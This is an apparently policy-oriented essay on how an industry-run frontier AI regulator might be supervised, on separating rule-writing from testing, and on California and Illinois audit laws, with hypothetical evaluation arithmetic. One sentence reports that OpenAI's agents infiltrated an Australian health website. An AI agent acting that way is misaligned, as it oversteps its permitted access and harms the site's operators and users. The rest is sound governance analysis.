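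Bernstein also expected regulators to decline as attention faded, but the commissions he described became rigid as they aged. On the threat account, members would instead tighten their rules again as soon as the danger of a takeover returned. This account is hard to test because governments do not need to carry out a threat that works, so decades without a takeover could mean either that the threat was strong or that everyone had forgotten it.

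### FINRA under the Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC can carry out its threat against the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in small pieces. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that every brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whose fees fund a $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as the SEC's. Taking over FINRA outright would nearly double the SEC's costs, so brokers have little reason to expect it.

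The SEC's everyday powers over FINRA are more credible. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect when it publishes them, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Major changes must first go through public comment and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also delete FINRA's rules or add its own. The Cato Institute traces much of this authority to 1975, when Congress widened the SEC's powers after experience had shown that self-regulation was falling short. Supervision did not prevent later failures. Thomas mentions Bernard Madoff's fraud and the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, which led the SEC to demand more public seats on the board of FINRA's predecessor.

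Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Each industry governor must have a recent or current tie to a member firm. If all 22 vote and the industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to win by 12 to 10. The "composition drift" that Nguyen and her colleagues describe would therefore have to affect only two public governors to change the outcome.

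Defenders can answer that if the board approves a weak rule, the SEC can reject or rewrite it. This power works better against weak proposals than against a failure to propose rules, because a board that has drifted toward its members' interests can stop proposing strict rules, and officials may not notice. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that board composition alone has never made a board independent, and they would rely on separate funding and outside evaluators instead.

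Thomas's design for an AI regulator tries to protect the board from drifting toward the industry's interests. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years. A nominating committee with an independent majority would nominate candidates, and each would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. The supervisor could veto a candidate. Thomas wants the independent governors to have the industry's respect, but his method also lets the industry block anyone it expects to be difficult. The supervisor's veto cannot fix this because it cannot put a blocked candidate on the board. Over several rounds of appointments, the rule might cause the drift it is meant to prevent.

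### Supervised bodies proposed for AI

Four related proposals for a supervised AI body circulated in the summer of 2026. They differ mainly in how soon the government could compel anyone.

The earliest of them, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026), calls for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) whose board would mix independent directors with industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it and would have an ultimate veto. At first, auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Checks against common standards would come later. Each developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report and sent it confidentially to the FARO. INPO also keeps its results secret, but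 the proposal has no equivalent of INPO's meeting of chief executives. Developers would need to see each other's results to feel the same peer pressure.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. Developers would share models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its release in the United States, wherever it was made. The body would write the first tests in consultation with developers, then build the ability to make secret tests that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. The plan depends on the voluntary stage ending. Developers who expect it to end have a reason to cooperate early, but they will also help decide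 when the tests have proved effective. Amodei, by contrast, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Within days, Bloomberg reported on a third plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to the report, carried by Claims Journal, the plan would create an independent regulator that reported to the SEC and let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set the standards. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test, or what the SEC would do. The plan appeared soon after the government placed restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that both companies called excessive. This fits the takeover argument well, because companies that the government has just restricted have good reason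 to prefer a predictable regulator in which they have a voice.

Thomas's design for the institution is the most detailed. Any company with a model trained using 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations would have to join, and the supervisor, not the members, would decide when to change that threshold. Developers would elect the industry's governors, so no company would have a seat by right, whereas in April he had proposed a seat for each member. He would build the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The supervisor's power over the budget would be less direct than a legislature's. But the funds would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, so no single developer could threaten to withhold money.

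Thomas also extends the takeover threat to rule-making. He argues that an SRO left alone would serve itself best by writing one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stopping. The supervisor should therefore be able to demand a rule on a given subject by a fixed date, and write its own if the response is inadequate. Federal energy regulators can already make such a demand of the body that sets standards for the electricity grid, but cannot impose consequences if it responds poorly. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers, along with authority to punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules and to act directly against a developer. This is close to the arrangement in DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model, and it addresses the problem of a board that gradually stops making rules.

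Thomas acknowledges that the supervisor's attitude will follow the party in power, because a president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In the toy case, p could fall from 60 to 15 per cent after one election. Thomas relies on the board's independence to steady the body when that happens, but an independent board can resist political pressure without giving the body's members any reason to fear a takeover.

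### Constitutional limits on private regulators

US courts expect private regulators to stay subordinate to public officials. Thomas explains that under the private nondelegation doctrine, the rules of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) cannot take effect unless the government approves them, and some courts have suggested that the government must also be able to edit them. Leaving enforcement entirely to the SRO would raise the same legal problem. Opponents of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a more recent private regulator that Congress empowered, have made similar arguments in court.

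The legal requirement is much the same as the economic one, that a public agency be able to overrule the private body. Thomas's two designs show how this power could slow the body down. In April he suggested that minor changes, such as updates to test benchmarks, could take effect at once while the agency kept the right to suspend them. Under his July design, the supervisor must approve every new rule, so a test may be out of date before it is approved.

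*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) raises an objection that closer supervision would not resolve. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has filed a brief against FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Under the Appointments Clause, people who exercise significant federal authority must take office through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation. Morgan argues that FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce securities law and write regulations although none of them took office that way. Thomas's board would be open to the same objection, since only the board could remove its members. Morgan sees a constitutional defect in the kind of independence from the president that Thomas considers a major advantage.

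FINRA still operates, and Morgan is an advocate in a continuing dispute. If his argument prevailed, Congress could still let the private body design and run tests, while reserving compulsory decisions for officials. The Cato Institute recommends a similar arrangement, in which a federal agency would either decide whether to punish a developer or block a model, or review such decisions before they take effect. The private body could no longer impose sanctions on its own, but the public threat would remain because the government would control them.

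### An AI body without a supervisor

INPO avoids these constitutional problems because no statute gives it power over anyone. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would avoid them for the same reason. But INPO works beside the NRC, which can close a reactor, and AI has no equivalent agency.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted federal involvement. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays The Information's reporting that the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. The government could still intervene later, but officials set no date and no consequence if the standards turn out to be weak.

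Some pressure could also come from the new Congress, which may legislate, or from Australia, whose proposed regulator could impose "significant penalties" on frontier developers operating there, according to Piper Alderman. The Australian government announced the regulator alongside the findings of a review into how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated one of its health websites. The plan has no draft legislation or starting date yet, and a country with a small share of the companies' customers cannot threaten them as strongly as the United States could. The Authority's members will therefore have to guess p when they write their first rules. If their estimate is low enough that lax rules seem to benefit them, the Authority could be weak from its first day, without any drift.

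## The view that rule-making and delivery should be in different hands

The threat of a takeover restrains an industry-run body only while its members believe it. Supporters of structural separation want a protection that would still work after an uneventful decade, so they propose dividing the work. A body that defines safety and is funded by the firms it tests can relax the definition whenever a paying member is about to fail. If one organisation writes the definition and another does the testing, neither can do this alone.

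### Relaxing the rule instead of failing the firm

In the hypothetical case of Halden 5, the model completed 23 per cent of a set of simulated break-ins, and the limit was 20. Suppose the body that wrote the rule also ran the test and relies on Halden's fees. It could fail the model and anger a company that helps pay its staff. It could record a false score below 20, but that would be fraud, and anyone who reran the test could expose it. Or it could raise the limit to 25, which is legal and requires no lying. The staff may even believe the change is justified, since AI tests do need frequent revision and Halden's complaint about the software may be partly right.

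Testers who can't change the limit must report the result of 23 or commit fraud. The rule-writers can still raise the limit, but they lose no fees if Halden fails. When both organisations publish their decisions, outsiders can also see whether the limit rose just after an important model exceeded it.

Separating the rule-writers from the testers achieves little unless the rule-writers are also independent of the developers. Rule-writers who depended on developers could set the limit too high, say at 40 per cent, before anyone had tested a model, and honest testers would then pass nearly everything.

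### Why divided regulators have less to sell

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives a formal argument for dividing regulatory work among several regulators. The regulators in its model are "nonbenevolent", so they will make a deal with the firm at the public's expense if they benefit from it. In the model, splitting tasks and monitoring among several regulators can act as a commitment against capture, because each one has less discretion to abuse.

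A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. Halden 5 must now pass a hacking test and a biology test, and its release is worth $100 million to Halden. If the model fails only one test, hiding that result is worth the full $100 million. If it fails both and one result comes out, Halden must delay the release anyway, so hiding the other saves only $10 million in repairs.

A single regulator that runs both tests knows both results. Whenever there is something to hide, it can demand almost $100 million for its silence and be sure that Halden will pay. If two regulators run one test each and do not share results, a hacking regulator that finds a problem cannot tell whether its silence is worth $100 million or $10 million to Halden. To be sure that Halden will pay, it can ask for no more than $10 million. The biology regulator is in the same position.

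The public benefits from having two regulators because the government can keep them honest with smaller rewards. It must make an honest report worth at least as much to them as staying silent for the firm, through pay, bonuses or career prospects. In the example, that reward falls from about $100 million for one regulator to $10 million for each of two. Real evaluators are more likely to be tempted by a renewed contract or a future job than by cash, but the same reasoning applies.

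Separation also has a drawback. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, compared a single regulator with two that deal with the same firm one after the other. With two regulators, the firm gained less from its private information, but allocative efficiency also fell, meaning some worthwhile activity did not go ahead. He argued that governments divide regulation because they cannot fully bind themselves to their own promises. An AI developer, for example, might have to delay a safe model for months while two bodies each demand their own precautions.

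### What the argument assumes

Most importantly, the separate parts must not collude. If the hacking and biology regulators compare results, they know as much as a single regulator would, and they can demand $100 million and share it. This could happen without a secret deal if a common board passed results between them, or if both avoided upsetting the companies that fund them.

Laffont and Martimort also limit their result to "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever it is hiding. The hacking regulator might instead gamble by asking for $100 million, which Halden would pay only if its biology result were clean. Otherwise Halden would refuse and could report the demand. If exposure costs the regulator the equivalent of $200 million, the gamble beats the safe $10 million when the chance of a clean biology result exceeds 70 per cent. Separation may therefore protect the public less when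 most tests find nothing wrong, because a regulator can then guess that it holds the only bad result.

Both regulators in this model monitor the firm, whereas the proposals for AI mostly separate rule-writers from testers. The model's reasoning still partly applies. Rule-writers who never see an individual firm's results do not know which rule changes would benefit which firms most, and testers who cannot change the rules can favor a firm only by falsifying a report. But rule-writers need test results to write good rules, so some critics doubt that the two roles can be kept separate at all.

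### Three functions and three sources of control

Nguyen and colleagues have the strictest rule about funding. Their three-part division keeps industry money out of the specifications. Developers would pay for shared equipment that lets outsiders compare results from different evaluators. For the evaluations themselves, they suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with non-profits such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil and political rights. Evaluators would also get access to unreleased models that companies use internally.

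Nguyen and colleagues would also separate the evaluators from the security services. A small group with security clearances, inside the intelligence community, would tell test designers about current threats but would not write the tests. The evaluators would publish unclassified ratings, give detailed findings to the company in confidence, and keep the most dangerous details of a model's capabilities classified. Without these arrangements, Nguyen and colleagues fear, the body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies and serve the agencies' priorities instead of the public's.

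The weak point of this view is its reliance on non-industry money for specifications. Its proponents do not say who would supply that money or who would punish a developer whose model failed. They also acknowledge that no institution has yet carried out frontier evaluations at scale. A specification body with a small donated budget could be independent and still fall years behind the models, which would give developers a good excuse to ignore it.

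### Outcomes and methods

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose leaving much more of the work to private organisations. They argue that governments currently cannot turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough, and that industry standards bodies, which can, end up making value judgments that belong to elected officials. Under their plan, the government sets the outcome, which may be a number, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars.

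Licensed private regulators then compete to deliver the outcome, and every company the law covers must buy services from one of them. A private regulator may write detailed requirements, monitor its clients and penalise them. It may also invent new methods, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal by the same two authors, explains that a private regulator keeps its licence only if it shows that its approach achieves the outcomes the government has set.

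This separates rule-making from delivery at a higher level than Nguyen and colleagues do. Only the government can relax the required outcome, but the private regulator both writes and runs the tests meant to achieve it. The regulator could therefore please a client by making a test easier, and the government would have to detect the change from the results.

Measuring outcomes would probably expose a lax private regulator when harms are frequent. A bank regulator whose clients approve more and more fraudulent payments will soon have bad figures. The risk of a rare disaster is much harder to measure. Suppose the government tolerates a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster among a private regulator's clients, and a lax regulator lets the chance rise to 5 per cent. The lax regulator still has a 77 per cent chance of a clean record after five years, against 95 per cent for a careful one. Officials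 would have to judge the lax regulator's methods long before its outcomes revealed the problem, which would take the technical expertise that the plan was meant to let them do without.

Competition among the private regulators could strengthen or weaken the drift toward companies' interests, since the companies choose which regulator to hire. *Both eyes open* (2023) presents a formal model in which regulators compete for AI companies' business, and says only that they "may compete to meet government targets". In the model, the government sets the regulators' incentives from outside and is powerful enough to make every company that wants to deploy advanced AI work with at least one regulator. Without such a government, a company that disliked every available regulator could deploy without one.

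### A standards board and outside auditors

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, wants an independent written standard and a corps of auditors who check that each developer has followed it. He objects to an ordinary agency because the president could now dismiss its head at will. He argues that much of what is needed already exists inside the companies. At Microsoft, a committee of senior executives writes the company's AI standard and a separate office enforces it. That office's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. The companies lack an outsider who checks that they followed their own procedures.

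His precedent is international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write standards, and he says it was a club for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. From 2001 the members of the standards board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

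In this account, the SEC brought about the separation by withholding something the accountants wanted until they gave up control. The standards also bind companies because governments require them, so an AI board set up the same way would need governments, or perhaps large customers and insurers, to insist on its standard.

Gadinis also observes that the European Union's AI Act copied structures that companies had already built. An AI standard based on the largest developers' existing practice would be quick to write, but it would mostly require what those developers already do. A start-up without a committee of senior executives might find it expensive to comply, even if its models were no more dangerous than theirs.

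### Separate staff under one board

Thomas would keep rule-making and enforcement in the same self-regulatory organisation, but with separate staff for designing tests and for enforcement. The enforcement staff would audit a developer's work from the selection of training data to the monitoring of released models. Governors would approve rules and decide disputes, but would not initiate either. Enforcement staff would first try to settle a contested finding with the developer, and formal hearings would be rare.

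The two staffs would still answer to one board. If Halden lost its dispute over the 23 per cent score, it could appeal to that board, which could also approve a higher limit. At that point, Thomas relies mainly on the supervisor, which would have to approve the new limit and would hear any further appeal. The supervisor would also impose heavy penalties, such as large fines or the suspension of a released model, while the private body would handle lighter ones, such as extra testing.

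He would also divide the work within the government. He would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is currently part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that does not regulate anyone. The centre's testing of models before release would move to the supervisor, while its standards development, international work and assessments of foreign adversaries' AI would stay at NIST. The officials who can block a model would then be separate from those who write technical standards.

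Thomas and Nguyen's group disagree about where developers' employees can safely help. Thomas would have developers lend them to the committees that draft rules, but would keep enforcement for the body's own staff, whereas Nguyen's group would have them help the engineers who build testing equipment. The Nguyen group's arrangement is better if the greatest danger is that a body relaxes its definition of safety, because a developer's employee on a drafting committee can propose that change directly. Thomas's arrangement lets people who know how the newest models work help draft the rules, and relies on the independent governors and the supervisor to catch self-serving drafts.

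### What California assigned to whom

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI systems' risks. The agency will publish its criteria for designating them and its procedures for suspending them.

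Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it wants to use. The agency identifies existing standards and consults working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the law does not require the agency to set any limit on what a model may do. In effect, California has made a public agency responsible for the quality of the examiners but lets them decide most of what the examination contains.

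Legislators had considered other ways to divide rule-making and delivery. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, shows that an early one let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission. According to a California Assembly analysis, the commission would have written the assessment standards, with one set for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding set for advanced safety. The legislature dropped that version, which came closest to having a public body set policy and private bodies implement it.

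Hiring a verifier is also voluntary under the enacted law, as the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, confirms. A court may take an audit into account if a model causes harm, but the audit does not settle the case. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

The second law covers a wider group of auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. Gadinis wrote in September that California had "registered the inspectors", but the register need not open until January 2029. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, so the state relies on standards that others have written. Auditors give their reports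 to the company they audit, and the law does not require anyone to publish them.

AB 1405 does more to separate auditors from their clients. An auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. Earlier versions would have extended that ban for 12 months afterwards, but the final version lets them take a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. The state can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

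### What Illinois assigned to whom

Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

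The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. Within that definition, each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous.

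Each year the developer hires an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

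If Halden were large enough for the law to cover it, it would set the 20 per cent limit itself. After a score of 23, it could raise the limit to 25, publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and pass its next audit. Illinois has separated the auditor from the developer but still lets the developer set the limit, which is the power that supporters of separation most want to remove.

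That option is less attractive because the law would require Halden to explain the change publicly and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and injured people cannot sue under it. A $3 million fine would matter to a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, but very little to one with revenue of $20 billion.

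### The designs and laws side by side

| Design or law | Who writes the rules | Who tests or audits | Who pays | Who imposes sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | A specification process free of industry money | Public-interest institutions | Non-industry funders for specifications; developers for shared tools | Not specified |
| Hadfield and Clark | Government for outcomes; licensed private regulators for detailed requirements | The private regulators | The companies they regulate | Private regulators against companies; government against private regulators |
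| Gadinis | An independent standards board | Outside auditors | A foundation pays the board in the accounting precedent | Governments make the standards binding in the accounting precedent |
| Thomas | The private body's technical staff, with approval from its board and the supervisor | The same body's enforcement staff | Companies that sell computing power | The private body for light penalties; the supervisor for heavy ones |
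| California SB 813 | The state for verifiers' qualifications; verifiers for their own metrics | Designated verifiers, if a developer hires one | The developer | The state, against verifiers only |
| California AB 1405 | Mostly outside standards bodies; the state for auditors' conduct | Registered auditors | The auditor's client | The state, against auditors only |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature for the definition of catastrophic risk; each developer for its own thresholds | An auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The Attorney General, against developers |

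Other governments are considering arrangements close to the one Hadfield and Clark proposed. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. LawAI objects that under such schemes developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, a conflict of interest that separating rule-making from testing does not remove.

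## The view that policy and implementation cannot be kept apart

In the case of Halden 5, testers could not change the 20 per cent limit, but they could have allowed the model fewer attempts at each break-in and truthfully recorded a score of 18 instead of 23. Critics who doubt that separation can work argue from choices like this one that a general rule leaves so much to settle that whoever implements a policy also makes it. If they are right, an industry body that only runs tests could still drift toward its members' interests, even if its independent rule-writers never changed the rule.

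### Why deliverers end up making policy

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973), a study of the US Economic Development Administration's jobs programme in Oakland, California. According to *Public Policy Implementation Modeling*, the programme was an ambitious federal attempt to reduce persistent unemployment among minorities in the late 1960s, and problems of implementation undercut it. Few people involved opposed the goal, but it left open which building projects to fund and how to hold employers to their hiring promises, and many participants had to agree on such details.

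A plan can easily change as it is carried out. If a programme depends on 30 decisions, for example, and each has a 95 per cent chance of going as the planners intended, the chance that all 30 will is only 21 per cent. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that people who design a policy should work out its delivery at the same time. O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* quotes their claim that apparently no one else had tried to distinguish policy from implementation. They drew the distinction to study how the two affect each other, which is different from giving them to separate organisations.

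In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) found the same problem inside single organisations. He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, prison guards could report an inmate for "silent insolence", so they had to decide whether a look was insolent.

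More detailed rules did not reliably solve this. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that Lipsky thought no one could expect staff to follow more than the basics. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law, so they chose whom to arrest. Lipsky also noted that managers want results, while staff need to get through their work quickly and safely, and that managers can back only a few of their instructions with serious penalties.

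AI testers face similar choices. When a model refuses a dangerous task, they must decide whether to record that it cannot do the task or keep trying to get around the refusal. But unlike a police officer, whose reasons for letting someone go may leave no trace, testers can use software that records every attempt. Lipsky accepted that senior officials shape the main features of a policy, such as benefit levels and eligibility, and that some jobs, such as traffic duty, involve little discretion. His argument therefore does not show that rule-writers are powerless, and how much power an AI tester has depends on the test.

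### Britain's executive agencies

The British government tried to separate policy from delivery on a large scale in its Next Steps reform of 1988, which left policy with ministers and gave operations to executive agencies, each under a chief executive. A public "framework document" set out each agency's goals and powers, and the chief executive was accountable for meeting performance targets (Polidano 1999, *The Bureaucrat Who Fell Under a Bus*). The documents usually left room for argument about which powers ministers had kept.

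The prison service of England and Wales became an agency in 1993. Its first chief executive, Derek Lewis, had revived struggling media companies but had never worked in government or run a prison. In 1994 the service met 15 of its 16 targets and the number of escapes fell by 80 per cent. But that September, six exceptionally high-risk prisoners, including five IRA members, broke out of Whitemoor prison and shot a guard. In January 1995 three more prisoners escaped from Parkhurst, on the Isle of Wight.

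Michael Howard, the minister responsible, asked General Sir John Learmont to investigate. In October 1995 Howard told Parliament that Learmont had not found that "any policy decision of mine" had caused the Parkhurst escape, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of debates. He announced Lewis's dismissal in the same statement. Jack Straw, his opposition counterpart, called the distinction between policy and operations "wholly artificial" and pointed out that officials had sent ministers 1,000 documents about the prison service in 83 working days. Howard denied interfering and said he had to be well informed to answer to Parliament.

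Each side had some evidence. Learmont found that the prison service had disregarded its own security manual, which is an operational failure on almost any definition. But he also recommended a single maximum-security prison for the most dangerous inmates. An inquiry had proposed one in 1966, but later governments chose to spread such prisoners among several prisons. That policy helped determine who was at Parkhurst, though not how well the staff guarded them. Straw also cited Learmont's conclusion that ground sensors would have prevented the escape. The lack of sensors could be a matter of policy if it followed from the budget, or of operations if a manager had put off installing them.

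Lewis sued, and The Independent reported that his writ listed 12 alleged incidents of ministerial interference in the service. The Home Office settled out of court, for £280,000 according to Polidano and £220,000 according to Statewatch's *UK*. In 1997 Ann Widdecombe, Howard's former prisons minister, accused him of putting strong pressure on Lewis to suspend Parkhurst's governor. Howard had described the suspension as an operational decision. Lewis called the distinction between policy and operations "no more than a political figleaf".

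Polidano nevertheless thinks critics have made too much of the case. He cites Robin Mountfield, a senior official, who observed that serious problems had emerged in only two of 124 agencies. Mountfield worked in the office responsible for the civil service, so he was hardly neutral, but a parliamentary committee also concluded that most agencies had little or no difficulty working within their framework documents. Ministers had also blamed prison managers before the prison service became an agency, after escapes from the Maze prison in 1983 and Brixton in 1991.

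The other troubled agency, the Child Support Agency, had to make absent parents pay towards their children's upkeep. When its costs overran, it concentrated on getting more money from parents who were already paying instead of tracing those who paid nothing. A memo telling staff about the new priorities leaked in August 1993, embarrassing the chief executive and her minister. The change affected which parents had to pay more and which could go on paying nothing, so it was a policy choice even though it concerned the agency's daily work.

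Most British agencies attracted little political attention. In 1995 members of Parliament sent hundreds of written questions and letters about each of a handful of agencies, and few or none about most of the others. Policy and operations may therefore have stayed separate mainly where no one had much reason to contest the division. A test of a leading AI model would probably attract as much attention as a prison does. If Halden 5 passed its test and then helped someone attack a hospital, the rule-writers and the testers could blame each other, citing a weak test or a vague rule.

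### Agencies and performance in 20 countries

Other governments also moved services into semi-autonomous agencies, and Overman and van Thiel (2016), in *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*, tested whether this had improved government in 20 countries. They compared the countries on several measures and found that using agencies had a negative effect on both public sector output and efficiency. Cingolani and Fazekas (2019), in *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*, describe how they measured value for money, by dividing a country's government performance score by government spending as a share of GDP. A government that scored 60 and spent 40 per cent of GDP would get 1.5. If it spent 50 per cent, it would get 1.2.

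Overman (2017) reports in *Lessen uit verzelfstandiging* that the negative relationship between the use of agencies and performance remained after adjusting for government spending, perceived regulatory burden and the balance between state and market in providing services. This does not prove that agencies caused the poor performance. In *The Proliferation of Autonomous Agencies*, a review of the dissertation in which Overman tested the same claim, Meijer (2016) objected that the data came from a single point in time. Some post-communist countries may have created agencies because their ministries were already performing badly. The negative relationship had also appeared only in recent years. In seven of the eight sectors where governments had used agencies before 1980, agencies were associated with better performance.

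Cingolani and Fazekas used a different method, analysing records of public contracts in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom from 2006 to 2016, and reached a more favourable result. They found that turning public bodies into agencies improved value for money by 2.8 per cent on average, with older agencies accounting for most of the gain. Both results may be right, since each agency could buy supplies more cheaply while the government as a whole became harder to coordinate.

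For an AI safety body, these studies are relevant mainly to the drawbacks of separation. They did not measure whether rules favoured the firms they regulated, and an agency can be inefficient without being captured. The reforms gave managers more freedom while separating them from ministers, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of separation.

Overman doubts that returning agencies to ministries would solve the problem. He argues that specialists such as mining inspectors would still know much more than their superiors and could use that knowledge to stay independent. The same would probably be true of AI testers in a department of a larger body. If the people who carry out policy also make it because they know more, merging them with the rule-writers would not by itself give the rule-writers control.

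### What an AI test leaves to the tester

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an independent body bars the release of any model that "can" break into a simulated power company's network. Halden's next model, Halden 6, has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2 per cent for one attempt, about 18 per cent for ten and about 87 per cent for a hundred. If each attempt costs $1,000 in computing and staff time, a tester with a budget of $10,000 will probably clear the model, while one with $100,000 will probably block the same model under the same rule.

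The tester also has to choose a pass mark. A single success in a hundred attempts may look like a fluke, so the tester might block the model only if it succeeds at least five times. Requiring five successes instead of one cuts the chance of blocking Halden 6 from 87 per cent to 5 per cent, even though it seems like ordinary scientific caution.

A less visible choice is how much effort to put into elicitation, or drawing out the model's abilities. A tester can give the model a simple instruction and record what it does, or spend weeks improving the instructions and supplying hacking tools. The extra work might raise the chance of success from, say, 2 to 6 per cent per attempt.

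| Test | Chance of blocking Halden 6 with little elicitation | Chance with more elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt, 1 success needed to block | 2% | 6% |
| 10 attempts, 1 success needed | 18% | 46% |
| 100 attempts, 1 success needed | 87% | More than 99% |
| 100 attempts, 5 successes needed | 5% | 72% |

No choice in the table is obviously dishonest, and the best one depends on which attackers the rule is meant to stop. Someone using a model to design a poison in private can try a hundred times and ignore the failures, but a hacker whose first failed attempt alerts the power company may get only one chance. Setting the number of attempts is therefore partly a policy judgment about which risks matter, and the tester has to make it if the rule-writers do not.

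An industry-run tester could cut the number of attempts from 100 to 50 one year and to 25 the next, and say each cut was to save money. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would fall from 87 per cent to 64 per cent and then to 40 per cent. Outsiders who saw only passes and failures might conclude that models were becoming safer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that testers of AI models do not report the uncertainty in their assessments, which would make it harder to notice that the testing had become weaker.

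### How supporters of separation can reply

Supporters of separation can answer that the rule in this example is a bad one. The rule-writers could replace "can" with a test budget, such as 100 attempts of five hours each with a named set of tools, and say that a single success blocks release. A tester who ran only ten attempts would then break the rule. This would move the number of attempts and the pass mark from implementation to policy.

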